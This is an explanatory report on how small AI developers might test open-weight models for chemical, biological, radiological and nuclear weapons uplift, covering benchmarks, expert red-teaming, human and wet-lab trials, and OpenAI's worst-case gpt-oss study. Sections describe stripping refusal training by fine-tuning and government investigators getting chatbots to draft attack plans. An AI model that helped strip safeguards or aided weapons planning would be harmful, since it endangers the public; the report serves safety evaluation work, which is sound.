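# Scarce expertise and classified knowledge as barriers to weapons-risk testing by small AI developers

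## What testing for weapons uplift involves

Before releasing a model, some AI developers test whether it would help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The largest companies have staff for this. But suppose the developer is a group of ten people who will release their language model next month as an open-weight model, meaning that they will publish its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and alter it. The ten know machine learning well, but none of them has worked with a dangerous pathogen or holds a security clearance. They don't know how to test whether their model could help someone build a weapon.

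### What the group is asking

The usual abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the risks they pose, is CBRN. A radiological weapon causes harm through radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion.

Uplift is how much further a person can get towards a harmful goal with a model than with the other means available to them, which in most studies are an internet connection and a search engine. A model that recites a textbook page on toxic chemicals therefore gives little uplift to anyone who can borrow the textbook from a library. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Measured uplift can be zero, and a bad assistant could make it negative.

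People often confuse uplift with marginal risk. Uplift is how much more a person with the model can do than a person without it, while marginal risk is the risk that releasing the model adds to what is already available, including from other open-weight models. A model could give a novice a lot of uplift over a search engine and still add almost no marginal risk, because an equally capable model has been free to download for a year.

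Some developers defend releasing a model by comparing it with existing open models. Meta argued in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that publishing a coding model was unlikely to add catastrophic risk, since it scored at or below comparable open models on chemical and biological tests. Another developer, Reflection, reasoned similarly about its Beam model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A small group can easily make this argument, because it can run the same questions on its own model and a rival's. But every developer can make it in turn. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases across successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each release looks acceptable alone. If each model is allowed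 to be slightly riskier than the last, the baseline rises without any single developer having to justify the total increase.

Tacit knowledge is one reason the group can't simply look up the answer. It is practical skill that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down, such as a technician's sense of why a cell culture has failed. Researchers disagree about how much the need for it stops novices from building weapons with a chatbot's help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews controlled laboratory studies in which tacit knowledge remained a substantial barrier, and also cites an analysis arguing that researchers overstate the barrier. A model's score on written questions exaggerates the danger if the barrier is high, but may be roughly accurate if it is low.

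An information hazard is harm that can result from spreading true information, including a test's questions or answers. Anyone who writes a thorough test of weapons knowledge must also write an answer key, which itself contains weapons knowledge.

### Three kinds of test

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a survey and proposal from Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) sorts current practice into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and trials with human participants.

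An automated assessment gives the model questions or tasks and scores the results with little human labour. The questions may be multiple-choice or open-ended, and some assessments ask the model to complete a multi-step task with software tools. Many are proxy benchmarks, which are sets of questions about knowledge close to the hazardous kind, chosen because they are safer to share. A developer can run one in an afternoon, repeat it on the next model and compare the two. The score measures knowledge or skill at a narrow task. Reflection says the public chemistry questions it used for Beam do not directly test the ability to develop or deploy a chemical weapon. A question set also leaves out the user. Someone planning a weapon would talk with the model for weeks, misunderstand it, try things and return with new problems. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that static tests cannot capture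 harms that arise in this way.

Low scores are probably more informative than high ones. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) make this point about OpenAI's hacking tests, where a poor result strongly suggests that a model lacks skills an attack would need, while a good result guarantees little. The same reasoning applies fairly well to biology, provided the testers tried hard to draw out the model's best performance.

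In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from a model. For CBRN work they need to be domain experts with working experience in a hazardous field, such as virologists or weapons physicists. An expert can follow up an odd answer, notice that a fluent paragraph is wrong, and find problems that no prepared question covers. Red-teaming is good at proving that a dangerous capability exists, but it measures uplift poorly because it usually has no comparison group. When a virologist and a model together produce something alarming, it is hard to know how much the virologist contributed. Zhang notes that results also depend heavily on who the testers were and what resources they had.

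Human trials estimate uplift by comparing how well participants perform a difficult task with the model and how well others perform it without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials so far, which was run for Amazon. Participants with little or no training in the relevant science wrote plans for fictional attacks, using either a search engine or the model. One group planned without the model and then revised with it, so that the study could separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether a model had contributed. A difference counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised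 ones.

The results show why the comparison group is worth including. Experts rated a sizeable share of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four CBRN domains, from 19% to 69%, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Expert review of the model's output alone would have raised concern in all four.

The experts' grades are estimates of what would have happened, because nobody carried out the plans or could have. A wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory tasks with or without a model's help, gets closer to practice. However, researchers generally have to substitute harmless work, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then argue that success at the substitute is evidence about the weapon. Chan and colleagues find larger uplift in digital tasks than in physical ones, and advise against comparing estimates across written, computer-based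 and laboratory studies.

Researchers also disagree about what a trial should produce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, rejects formal hypothesis testing in favour of a rich description of how a model changes people's work, arguing that regulators and designers don't currently face a go/no-go decision. That may be right for regulators, but the ten-person group does face one, and it would still have to set a threshold even with a rich description.

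None of these methods can certify a model as safe. According to Zhang, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. When testers fail to get harmful help from a model, the model may be harmless or they may have asked badly, so the best evidence a developer can get is that competent people looked hard and found little.

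### What the tests consume

Every one of these tests draws on some mixture of four inputs:

- people who know the field
- laboratories
- dangerous or secret information
- legal permission to handle that information

Small developers can usually buy expert time, because experts sell it and the sale rarely endangers anyone else. But it is expensive, and testing can require a lot of it. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 usable participants, and needed 67 experts to grade the plans. The technical graders had a doctorate in the relevant field or were well on the way to one, had specific weapons expertise, or had spent decades in technical roles around nuclear reactors. Gupta and colleagues found them through professors and other institutional contacts. A group with no contacts in the field has a harder time finding experts and little basis for judging whether the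 ones it hires are any good.

Laboratories can also be hired, but a trial needs one for long enough to run many participants through slow work, along with staff to supervise them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large wet-lab study that the Forum, an industry body supported by the leading AI companies, is funding jointly with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. If organisations of that size split the cost, a ten-person group will not fund such a study alone. The result also goes out of date quickly, since the next model may behave quite differently.

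People who hold dangerous information have reason to refuse to sell it at any price, because each new holder is another possible leak. The same forum update mentions a collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats whose publication was waiting on an information-hazard review. Holders can sometimes remove the sensitive material and share the rest. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how the makers of a public question set did this so that the test would not cause harm itself. Filtering makes a test shareable, but the test then measures the feared risk less directly.

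Neither a well-funded start-up nor a volunteer project can buy legal permission for this testing from a private supplier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, warns that researchers who run or publish studies of AI assistance with weapons may inadvertently breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The barrier is more explicit for nuclear weapons, because the US Atomic Energy Act classifies design information by default, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that the Act applies even to academic researchers.

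### Why open weights change the test

A company that serves a model only through its own systems can release it despite an unclear test result. In 2025 several large developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that they released the models anyway, with stronger filters on user requests and model answers. They could also watch for misuse and close accounts.

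Once the ten-person group publishes the model's weights, people can run it on their own machines, where the group can't see how they use it, and nobody can recall the copies. Options short of full release, such as giving vetted researchers access first, are available only before publication. The outcome also affects other countries, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

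When a developer releases a model's weights, the safeguard that remains is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is fragile. A small amount of further training can undo it, according to Tse and colleagues, and even retraining for an ordinary purpose can weaken it. Misusers don't each need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the refusal training and republish the model for everyone else. A test that counts refusals therefore measures a safeguard that may be gone within a week of release. Tse and colleagues conclude that the developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it after altering it.

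Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to test the model as a malicious party might modify it. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the principle that testing should cover a reasonable range of the modifications such a party could feasibly make. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They then modified the model as that adversary might. One altered version no longer refused requests, and another had also been trained to be as capable as possible in biology.

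On one set of written biology questions, the version meant for release scored zero only because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. A tester who saw only the first score would have learned almost nothing about what the model knew. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI judged that it added little to what existing open models offered. Newer models have since surpassed all the models in that comparison, but the testing method is still current.

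For a private test, a competent ten-person machine-learning team could train a model to stop refusing. Pushing the model's biological ability to the limit is harder. OpenAI used its own best training methods and datasets partly built with outside specialists, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. The more demanding version of the test therefore still depends on domain experts, whom the small team lacks.

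Many groups may not need to go that far. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, and most models from small teams are well below it. Specialised tools can be an exception, because a program that is useless at conversation may still be among the best in the world at designing proteins, a capability that matters for biological risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high misuse potential and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source.

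### Who counts as a small developer

In this report, a small developer is a company, university group, nonprofit or volunteer project that releases models but has no in-house weapons-risk specialists. Because the definition depends on expertise rather than headcount, a company with several hundred engineers and no biologist counts as small, while a five-person biosecurity laboratory that trains models may not.

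The category could also include some prominent developers, though it is hard to tell from outside. Zhang surveyed the twelve frontier developers that had published safety policies by April 2026 and found that the most prominent made closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not said publicly which attackers they worry about. They may still employ specialists, but their silence leaves newcomers with few open-weight examples to learn from.

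A small developer has to work out separately how to get each input that testing requires. It may be able to buy the input from a contractor, or borrow it from a larger laboratory or a nonprofit. An expert may also be able to put their judgement into a form that non-experts can use, as a virologist does by writing a question set. If none of these works, either a state provides the input or the developer releases its model without it.

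## What experts contribute to biological and chemical tests

Once an expert has written a set of questions, people without the expertise can run it, so question sets are probably the easiest form of expert judgement for a small developer to use. The main example here is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes biological-risk tests and runs them for AI developers, published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025.

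### Choosing the threat

"Biological weapons" is too broad a subject to test, so an expert first has to decide which part of it matters. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants did this for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer attacks. They mapped the stages of an attack from first idea to use, then wrote questions that an attacker might face at each stage. In biology, they focused on agents that spread from person to person because they expected these to pose most of the new risk.

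In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai explains that each test measures one capability and that testers combine several to cover one route to an attack. If a different route starts to look more worrying, they can recombine the existing tests.

For the virology test, SecureBio's staff chose laboratory methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse, along with some closely related ones. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that they left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that they judged too hazardous to include. A developer who receives only a percentage can't see these decisions, which determine what the percentage measures. A model could do badly on this test and still be useful to someone working with bacteria or toxins.

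Experts also have to decide what a model should refuse to discuss. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio test of refusals, uses 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144, some of which concern alarming subjects but ask only for harmless or widely known facts. Every prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus. A machine-learning engineer drawing the same line would probably rely on frightening words. The test is designed to catch models that do this, so its prompts vary in tone, length and directness to prevent a model from telling by vocabulary alone which ones to refuse.

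### Writing questions that a search engine can't answer

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six. It recruited some of them by email. Talking to people at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting also worked well, because such a project is hard to explain in a message to a stranger.

Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the number of experts as 57, perhaps counting only those whose questions were kept.) Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited every question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. People without virology training then tried the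 questions with a web search, and SecureBio dropped any that they could answer. This process removed more than a third of the submissions, leaving 322 questions.

The web search matters because the test is supposed to measure tacit knowledge. If the answer is on a web page, a novice could have found it without the model, and the model may have memorised the page in training.

SecureBio has since revised the test. The version that Reflection used for *Beam Model Technical Report*, dated 24 July 2026, has 279 questions, 172 with images and 107 without. The original had 221 with images and 101 without. Because the number of text-only questions rose, SecureBio must have done more than delete questions. It may have made the changes because in 2025 it had noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, but this is a guess.

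Scores on the 2025 and 2026 versions of the test are not directly comparable. A developer whose model can't read images can use only the 107 text questions, which are 38% of the test.

### Exact-match scoring

In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones. It scores a point only if its selection matches the answer key exactly.

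This makes random guessing unlikely to succeed. Each statement is either selected or left out, so a question with *n* statements has 2ⁿ possible selections. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, compared with 1 in 4 on an ordinary four-option question.

The drawback of exact-match scoring is that competent people can get low scores. SecureBio gave its virologists questions from the areas they considered their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. Suppose, as a simplification, that someone judges each of a question's *n* statements correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Their chance of getting the whole question right is then *p*ⁿ. Someone who judges 86% of individual statements correctly would therefore score about 22% on ten-statement questions.

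The same arithmetic exaggerates gaps between a model and a person. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the original test, about twice the virologists' average, but that doesn't mean it knows twice as much as a virologist. On ten-statement questions, its score would correspond to being right about 92% of the time on each statement, against 86% for the virologists. On four-statement questions, it would be roughly 81% against 69%. These figures aren't exact, because the statements within a question aren't independent.

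### What the expert baseline is for

A raw score means little to someone outside the field, so testers also give the questions to experts for comparison. On the matched sets of questions, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also beat the median expert, and it was released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out.

Another explanation from SecureBio for the virologists' low scores is that individuals often miss the consensus recorded in each answer, which a few virologists reached through anonymous review and editing. In a laboratory, a virologist would ask a colleague. Comparing a model with a virologist working alone therefore overstates the model's scientific ability. The comparison may still be fair for judging risk, because someone planning an attack in secret can't easily ask colleagues either.

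Testers choose expert baselines in different ways, and the choice can change the result a lot. OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, to a short-answer format and used the 80th-percentile expert score, 54%, as its baseline. AI Frontiers reports an average expert score of 79% on the original version. A developer that compares a model's score in one format with the expert baseline from the other could make the model look much safer or much more dangerous than it is.

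A model can also be dangerous even if it scores below an expert baseline. AI Frontiers points out that some company thresholds are now so high that virologists, who have enough skill to do serious harm, might fall below them. If virologists who average 22% could misuse what they know, a score of 20% doesn't show that a model is safe.

### Grading free answers

A program can grade selected statements, but chatbot users get paragraphs, which someone has to check for accuracy. In specialised biology, that used to mean paying a biologist to read them.

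Many developers now ask experts to write the marking scheme and use other models to apply it. The February 2026 version of World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, has 96 text-only questions. Each comes with a reference explanation and an expert's list of what a correct answer must contain and which scientific errors count against it. *Beam Model Technical Report* used three open-weight models to grade the answers by majority vote.

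Grading without biologists is appealing because the tests produce so many answers. Reflection ran 13 models three times each on World-Class Biology and on the refusal test, for a total of nearly 25,000 answers. A small developer could not pay biologists to read that many, and it would have to pay them again for the next model.

A model jury is probably good enough for the refusal test. The graders only have to judge whether an answer addresses the request, and even a wrong answer counts as compliance, so the task needs little biology. Grading World-Class Biology is harder, because a grader may have to recognise that an unexpected answer is correct. All three models on the jury were also among the 13 whose answers it graded. A model that gets a point wrong when it answers may well get it wrong again when it grades. The other two can outvote it, but models are trained on much of the same text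 and may share the mistake.

A marking scheme also limits the jury to what its writers anticipated. On a computer-based DNA task in the same report, approaches not covered by the scheme earned little or no credit. They may well have deserved none. But an expert should be able to notice when an unusual method works, whereas a jury tied to a marking scheme is likely to miss it.

Little or no published work seems to compare model juries with expert graders on questions like these, so nobody outside the companies can say how often the two disagree. A cheap partial remedy is to have a biologist regrade a random sample of answers without seeing the jury's grades. Even a hundred answers would show whether the disagreements are rare errors or a pattern. Model juries can replace most of the hours that experts used to spend on grading, but an expert still has to write the marking scheme, and for now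 somebody has to check the juries' grades.

### Judging whether a plan would work

A plan can fail even if every sentence in it is true, because a step is missing or two steps don't fit together. Gupta and colleagues had technical experts score each stage of their participants' plans for accuracy and completeness and estimate its chance of success. A separate panel of operational experts estimated whether the security forces would interrupt the work. The study needed both kinds of expert because a good chemist may not know how likely the police are to notice a purchase.

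Even professional investigators can't make these judgements alone. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government for Congress, published the results of a covert test of four popular chatbots. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and obtained plans for two attacks with explosives and two on the electrical grid. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that a bomb squad commander read the explosives plans and confirmed that the devices would detonate. The auditors also did their own research and visited sites. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists errors they found, including inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers.

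The experts could judge whether the plans were viable, but not how much the chatbots had helped. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic objected that the GAO had not measured this uplift because it made no comparison without a model. Someone using a search engine might have produced equally viable plans.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

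OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss used expert work at nearly every stage. Wallace and colleagues continued training a near-final version of the model to raise its biological ability. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They also gave the model a web browser, because browsing had improved biology results in OpenAI's earlier work.

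The training material included public biology questions, among them the biological and chemical parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and a tacit-knowledge collection that OpenAI had built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI also used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them, because the model trailed human experts most at spotting protocol errors.

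For one of the tests, called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI needed material that no model could have been trained on. It asked scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not online. A protocol from a publication qualified only if the scientist had significantly changed several steps. The scientist then wrote three questions about each protocol, each of which introduced a mistake, described what would happen as a result, and asked what had gone wrong. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after other experts had checked their quality.

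Twelve other scientists with doctorates then answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline. OpenAI set its warning level at the 80th percentile of their scores. With 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score, so recruiting one or two different scientists could have moved the warning level noticeably.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). It did about as well as Kimi K2 on the tacit-knowledge questions and slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On long written answers about biological threats, its differences from all three were too small to distinguish from noise. It was clearly ahead of every rival only on TroubleshootingBench, as was the unaltered gpt-oss. TroubleshootingBench, which had the most original expert work behind it, therefore separated the models best. That could be a coincidence,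 but it is what one would expect if the other tests had partly leaked into all the models' training data.

SecureBio did an outside assessment using four of its own tests, including the 101 text-only virology questions. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so DeepSeek was the only open-weight competitor in this part of the study.

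OpenAI gave its own model the extra training but did not do the same for the rivals, which a malicious group could also have improved. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools simple, so a determined group might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

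The rival models in OpenAI's study are now badly out of date. Reflection compared its Beam model with 12 open-weight models for a report published in November 2026, and only gpt-oss had also appeared in OpenAI's study. On SecureBio's test of work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models, including Beam, scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the expert reference of 31%. On the text-only part of the revised virology test, experts scored 21.1%, Beam scored 52%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

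OpenAI was also somewhat reassured that gpt-oss did no better overall than o3, which it had judged below its threshold for high risk. The virology questions have changed since o3 scored 43.8%, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but open-weight models have very likely passed o3's level too. A small developer can still copy the study's design, but it would need a different list of comparison models, and a score close to gpt-oss's wouldn't show that its model is harmless.

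### When models outscore the experts

Cai describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated", meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. On the human-pathogen test, the five best models in Reflection's comparison were within one percentage point of each other. If the test's 100 questions are a sample of all those the experts might have written, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the results give almost no information about how those five models rank.

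The answer key also becomes harder to trust. When models consistently disagree with it, they may share a mistake, or the experts may have been wrong. Asking another virologist provides little evidence if the typical virologist gets fewer than a quarter of the questions right. A panel would be more reliable, since the key itself came from several people agreeing. Ultimately, settling a dispute about an experiment requires running it. SecureBio has already checked some model-written protocols in a laboratory, though that costs far more than editing a question.

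People who score lower than a model in virology overall can still write good questions for it, because they only need to know the answers to their own questions. They may have learned an answer by spending three months finding out why their own cells kept dying, for example. Unpublished experience of this kind should remain useful for as long as models have no access to it, but it is becoming scarcer. World-Class Biology relies on knowledge that few people have, which also limits who can review the questions. If only three people in the world can answer a question, including the person who wrote it, at most two others are competent to review it.

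Grading may be the harder problem. Once a model outperforms the available experts, other models of similar ability are best able to follow its answers, but a developer has no independent way to check their grades. An expert who wrote a question from experience can recognise the expected answer but may not be able to tell whether a different answer is a mistake or an improvement.

For now, most of the industry relies on the same source of biological expertise, SecureBio. According to its *2025 in Review*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in connection with major releases. A small developer can use the same tests and compare its results with those of the largest companies. But if SecureBio's staff have overlooked a threat, many developers have probably overlooked it too. SecureBio also treats the relation between test scores and real-world risk as an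 open question.

### Chemistry

Much less has been published on chemical testing. The standard public resource is WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which had 412 questions in the 2024 paper and 408 in the set that Reflection ran in 2026. The largest group of questions covers general knowledge of toxic and explosive materials, and others cover making, buying, purifying, checking and using them. The full WMDP benchmark, which also covers biology and computer security, cost more than $200,000 to write, or roughly $50 a question.

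The authors asked about facts that someone would need beforehand or facts from a neighbouring subject, and deliberately left out the most useful knowledge. They immediately removed any question that an expert thought was sensitive. Two more experts then checked every remaining biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Lawyers also helped check that publication would comply with US export rules on military and dual-use technology, which can apply to technical information as well as goods.

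As a result, a model could know everything in WMDP-Chem and still lack the details that make a weapon work, or know those details without the test revealing it. Li and colleagues tested how well the public questions stand in for the private ones in biology. They kept 122 of the biology questions they had removed as a private test, and report that models with lower public scores also did worse on the private questions. But they tested only two models, each before and after an attempt to delete its hazardous knowledge. For chemistry, the assumption that the public questions are a good proxy rests on the judgement of the people who wrote them.

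The standard test procedure is another problem. Reflection followed it, taking whichever of the four answer letters the model rated as most probable before it had written anything. Models that work best by reasoning at length get no chance to do so, which may partly explain why chemistry scores look modest. GPT-4 scored 59.7% in 2024, and the 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, with Beam at 62.4%. A developer that wants to know what its model can do should run the questions a second time with reasoning allowed.

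The questions are public, so they may also be in a new model's training data, where OpenAI deliberately put them in its study. A high score may therefore reflect memorization, which is another reason to trust low scores more than high ones, provided the test gave the model a fair chance.

A chemist who questions the model directly can test much more than a four-option multiple-choice question can. Li and colleagues note that someone making a chemical weapon would have to work outside a regulated laboratory, where buying materials and controlling a reaction are much harder. A textbook answer that is correct for a university laboratory may therefore be useless in a garage. An experienced chemist can spot this and check whether the model recognises the problem and offers a realistic way round it.

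Few developers publish detailed results of such work. The clearest expert-graded result for chemistry comes from Gupta and colleagues, in a single trial of one company's model. Graders sometimes rated the model's instructions as expert-level, but the trial did not confirm material uplift in chemistry. Gupta and colleagues also cite a review of how AI companies report their chemical and biological tests, which found that no model report met all of the review's criteria. OpenAI's safety policy treats biology and chemistry as a single category, but all eight tests that its gpt-oss study ran in that category were biological.

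Private developers mostly cannot test with real chemical agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development and production of chemical weapons. It allows small quantities of the most dangerous agents for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and member states must enforce these limits through their own laws. A government defence laboratory can work within the limits, but a start-up that wanted to test whether a chatbot could help a novice make a nerve agent would find it very hard to show that it qualified, and the test would also endanger the novice.

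Researchers could substitute harmless compounds for dangerous ones, much as laboratory trials in biology use low-risk bacteria, but a chemist would have to judge whether the substitute task is hard in the same ways as the real one. No comparable trial in chemistry appears to have been published.

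## What laboratory trials add and demand

Researchers have published only a few wet-lab trials of whether models help novices in biology. The largest involved 153 people, lasted eight weeks and cost $1.9 million, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had doubled the success rate or made no difference.

### Why a high written score may not carry over

A model can outscore experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and still be of little use to a beginner. Virologists wrote the test's questions in their own vocabulary and had already picked out the relevant details. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, guess which details matter, describe them to the model and then judge the answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest that novices may not recognise an incomplete answer or know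 what to ask next. Some of the skill is also tacit, such as seeing that cells look unhealthy.

### How the largest trial worked

Hong and most of the paper's other authors work at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They advertised for novices at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston, and accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About 80% of the recruits were undergraduates, and half of all recruits had a background in biological subjects. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing.

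An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and 76 to a group with only the internet. The model group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. The internet group could read websites and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools, email and chat so nobody could ask for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

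Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, between June and August 2025, to attempt five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive
- joining pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring an amount of RNA

Together the tasks simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers call the middle three the core sequence. The materials contained no human pathogens, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so a person who succeeded at all five would not have made anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

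The graders did not know who had used a model. Each participant worked under a pseudonym and submitted samples under a secret code. Two couriers, who took no part in grading, mixed the groups' samples. Most pass marks were numerical, such as the percentage of cells still alive, which left little room for opinion.

An outside ethics board approved the protocol, and a biosafety committee was also involved. A separate advisory board of virology, biosecurity and national security experts assessed the risk of publishing the results before authorising publication. The researchers registered their main hypothesis before the work began and their analysis plan before they learned which group each participant had been in.

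### What it found

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The models look slightly better on individual tasks, though the cell culture result is suggestive at best. On that task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others weakens the randomisation. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, and did not correct for testing several tasks.

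For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the model group than in the comparison group reached the step. The exception was the DNA task, which slightly fewer people in the model group finished. The model group placed its first orders sooner but was no quicker to order the right things, because the models often gave people wrong sequences and materials.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that a person with a language model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a person without one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access to a language model could lower the success rate by about a quarter, leave it unchanged, or more than double it. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than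 the comparison they had planned.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems right. For the core sequence, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher. A 15-point rise is therefore very unlikely. But a doubling, from 6.6% to about 13%, is still possible, and it could matter a great deal if one success is enough to cause a disaster. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

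The trial's plan assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. Both sets of predictions were much too high, especially for novices with models.

The trial also has little bearing on people who already have some training, who may be the more worrying users. It didn't test whether a novice could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the model group came to think the models helped less than expected, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

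### Why other studies report different effects

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, ran a much smaller pilot, published in December 2025 as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took about three days, and everyone was allowed a second attempt.

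On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four with o1 and three without had finished. Of those who finished, chemical analysis confirmed the protein for only three with o1 and two without. If o1 had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that favourable to it half the time.

Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups. The pilot was more useful for showing what can go wrong when someone uses a model at a lab bench. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave participants instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did better, but its long answers slowed participants down.

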